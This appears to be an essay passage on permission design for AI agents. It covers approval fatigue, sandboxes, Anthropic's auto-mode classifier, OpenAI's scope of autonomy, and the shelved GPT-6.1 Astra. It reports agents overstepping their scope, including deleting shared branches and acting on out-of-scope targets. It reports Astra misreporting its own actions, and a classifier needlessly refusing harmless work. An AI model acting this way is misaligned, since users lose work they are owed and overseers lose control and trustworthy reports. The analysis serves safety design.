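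Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six testers missed the command even early on. The testers were working in a test environment, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to argue for replacing the prompts.

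The two-path example shows roughly how such answers affect a robot that relies on them. Suppose the user always approves changes she would accept, but notices only some of the changes she would reject. Also assume that the robot asks in the best order and believes her answers.

| User | Robot does the task acceptably | Robot changes something she wanted left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notices every unwanted change | 0.42 | 0 |
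| Notices 13.6% of them | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Approves everything | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 |

Asking for permission is a safeguard only to the extent that the user is willing to refuse. A user who approves everything gets the same results as with the default-allow robot, and one as inattentive as the testers gets only slightly better results.

People also change their settings so that the agent stops asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered everything written in a common programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. When a default-deny rule triggers too many prompts, users can therefore end up changing it to default-allow.

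Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections must have been about taste or design rather than safety, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But a plan shows what a series of actions is for, and users see it once, before the work starts. The robot in the grid has a similar advantage because it asks only about features that determine which route it should take.

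### Setting boundaries to avoid questions

Designers can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks by limiting what it can affect. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where a program can work without touching the rest. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025. Inside it, the agent may change files in its working folder and connect to approved internet addresses, and it asks for permission only when it tries to go further. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

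A sandbox applies default-deny by location instead of by kind of effect. The agent may do something new to a file in its folder, because any damage stays there, but it needs permission for even a familiar change outside the folder. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining which effects are novel. For a robot, a workshop where its owner has left nothing valuable could serve as a similar sandbox.

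A sandbox helps less when the task itself has to affect the outside world, as publishing a website or sending an invitation does. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and says that anything needing wider access breaks the isolation.

### An automatic approver and its needless refusals

Anthropic added an auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, answers permission requests. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review later. The classifier compares every other action with more than twenty rules describing harmful kinds of action, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

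On that last point, the classifier's instructions are close to default-deny: "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent began deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on her own machine. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent.

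An approver this strict could easily cause the same collapse into inaction. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A quick first check, with instructions to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower check with more reasoning then released most of those.

Even a 0.4% rate of needless refusals adds up over a long job. An agent that took 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one such refusal if the mistakes were independent. Usually this does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way. But if the task requires the blocked effect, the same rule will block every other way.

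The cause of the needless refusals is less clear. The classifier doesn't measure novelty. It checks whether an action resembles those in its rules and whether there are signs that the user agreed to it, so it is more likely to refuse a harmless command that looks like a mass deletion than one that is merely unfamiliar. Anthropic's figures don't separate refusals caused by resemblance from those caused by unfamiliarity.

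One of its comparisons suggests that missing information about the user matters. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The full classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix that did more good than harm.

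According to Anthropic's later report, the classifier blocked far more of the testers' dangerous commands than the people did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that people had approved. People caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged.

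In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team accounts, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic had earlier conceded that someone who carefully checks every action may be worse off with the classifier.

### Agreeing on a scope beforehand

A user can also settle many questions at once, before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" for longer tasks. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask.

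In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes direct flights, three nights in a hotel near the meetings, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations. The user can approve all of this with one answer instead of approving each taxi, and the agent can then book a hotel that neither of them knew about beforehand.

The agent may not act outside its scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider scope. OpenAI compares this with the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives a program only the access it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed that principle alongside fail-safe defaults. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the agent keeps asking about trivial things, because users may start confirming everything out of habit.

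Within its scope, the agent uses judgement, and OpenAI wants it to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it might suggest archiving them instead. The *Model Spec* counts producing text as a possible side effect, since it can take up the user's time and money, so an agent banned from causing any side effects couldn't even ask for permission. OpenAI asks only that side effects be proportionate to the task.

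If the user's wishes remain unclear, the agent should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible possibilities. This resembles worst-case planning, but the agent has far fewer preferences to consider because it is also supposed to assume that its user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. It can therefore ignore unusual preferences, such as wanting to keep a bucket of old bathwater. In an explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

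Under the *Model Spec*, the model should still default to inaction in one situation, when two of the highest-level rules conflict. These rules are mostly prohibitions meant to prevent severe harm, so this default applies to far fewer cases than a ban on everything new would.

OpenAI notes that its models don't yet follow the document fully.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the opposite failure

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't ask for permission often enough. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes problems with "scope authorization" in internal tests. The model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report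 accurately what it had done.

The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks without help and showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task runs into difficulties.

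Laziness in this sense isn't quite the same as collapse into inaction, since a model may give up because the work is hard, not because its rules forbid every way of doing it. But the two look alike to the user, and a developer who trains a model to persist through difficulties may also be training it to go ahead when it lacks permission. Jain's account supports the collapse argument insofar as it shows that developers find caution and usefulness conflict in practice, but it doesn't show that an agent must be either idle or reckless.

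The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seen a similar failure in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some simulated cybersecurity tests, the model continued acting against a target after its instructions had said that anything not listed was out of scope, which is a default-deny rule. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it, as a default-allow agent would. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have suspected that the targets weren't real.

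The linear program that Zhang and colleagues used couldn't return a policy that broke their ban, but a language model can still break a ban in its instructions. This is one reason to enforce a scope from outside the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (July 2026) reported Anthropic's argument that safety should rest on fixed limits to the files, networks and programs an agent can reach, and not only on permission prompts or the model's own restraint. Those limits have also failed, sometimes through routes the designers had deliberately left open, and Anthropic has revised its designs as a result.

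### Users who are away, and questions they can't judge

An agent that asks for permission can work only as fast as someone answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes asking before every file change and command as a safe default, but notes that the user then can't start a large task and walk away. While it waits for an answer, the agent does nothing, just as it would under default-deny.

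Auto mode reduces this problem without removing it. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. Anthropic says that if no one is available to ask, Claude Code shuts down the process. Shutting down is usually acceptable for a coding job, but it would be a poor outcome for the car on the winding road, and even an attentive passenger couldn't answer a question about the hedge in time.

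The agent could ask all its questions before the user leaves, but it would then need to ask more. In the two-path example, the robot needs 1.7 questions on average when it can use each answer to choose the next question. If it must ask everything at once, it has to ask about all three features to be sure of settling the matter. A long job also raises questions that nobody could have listed at the start. An agreed scope works better for these. For example, a budget of $4,000 covers hotels the user has never thought about. OpenAI adds a time limit to every scope, after which the agent must stop until the user agrees to a new one.

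Even a user who is present and alert can't usefully answer some questions. Zhang and colleagues assume that she understands what each feature means, and she does when the feature is a carpet or a box. But a coding agent may ask her to approve a long command whose consequences depend on files she has never opened, and that can be as hard to judge as Liampas's reward functions.

Asking therefore works best when the missing information is about what the user wants. In Stuart_Armstrong's bucket example, the owner can immediately tell the robot that the bathwater is precious to her. If the robot asks whether a slightly different balance of salts would spoil an industrial process, she may know no more than it does, and her permission wouldn't make the spill safer.
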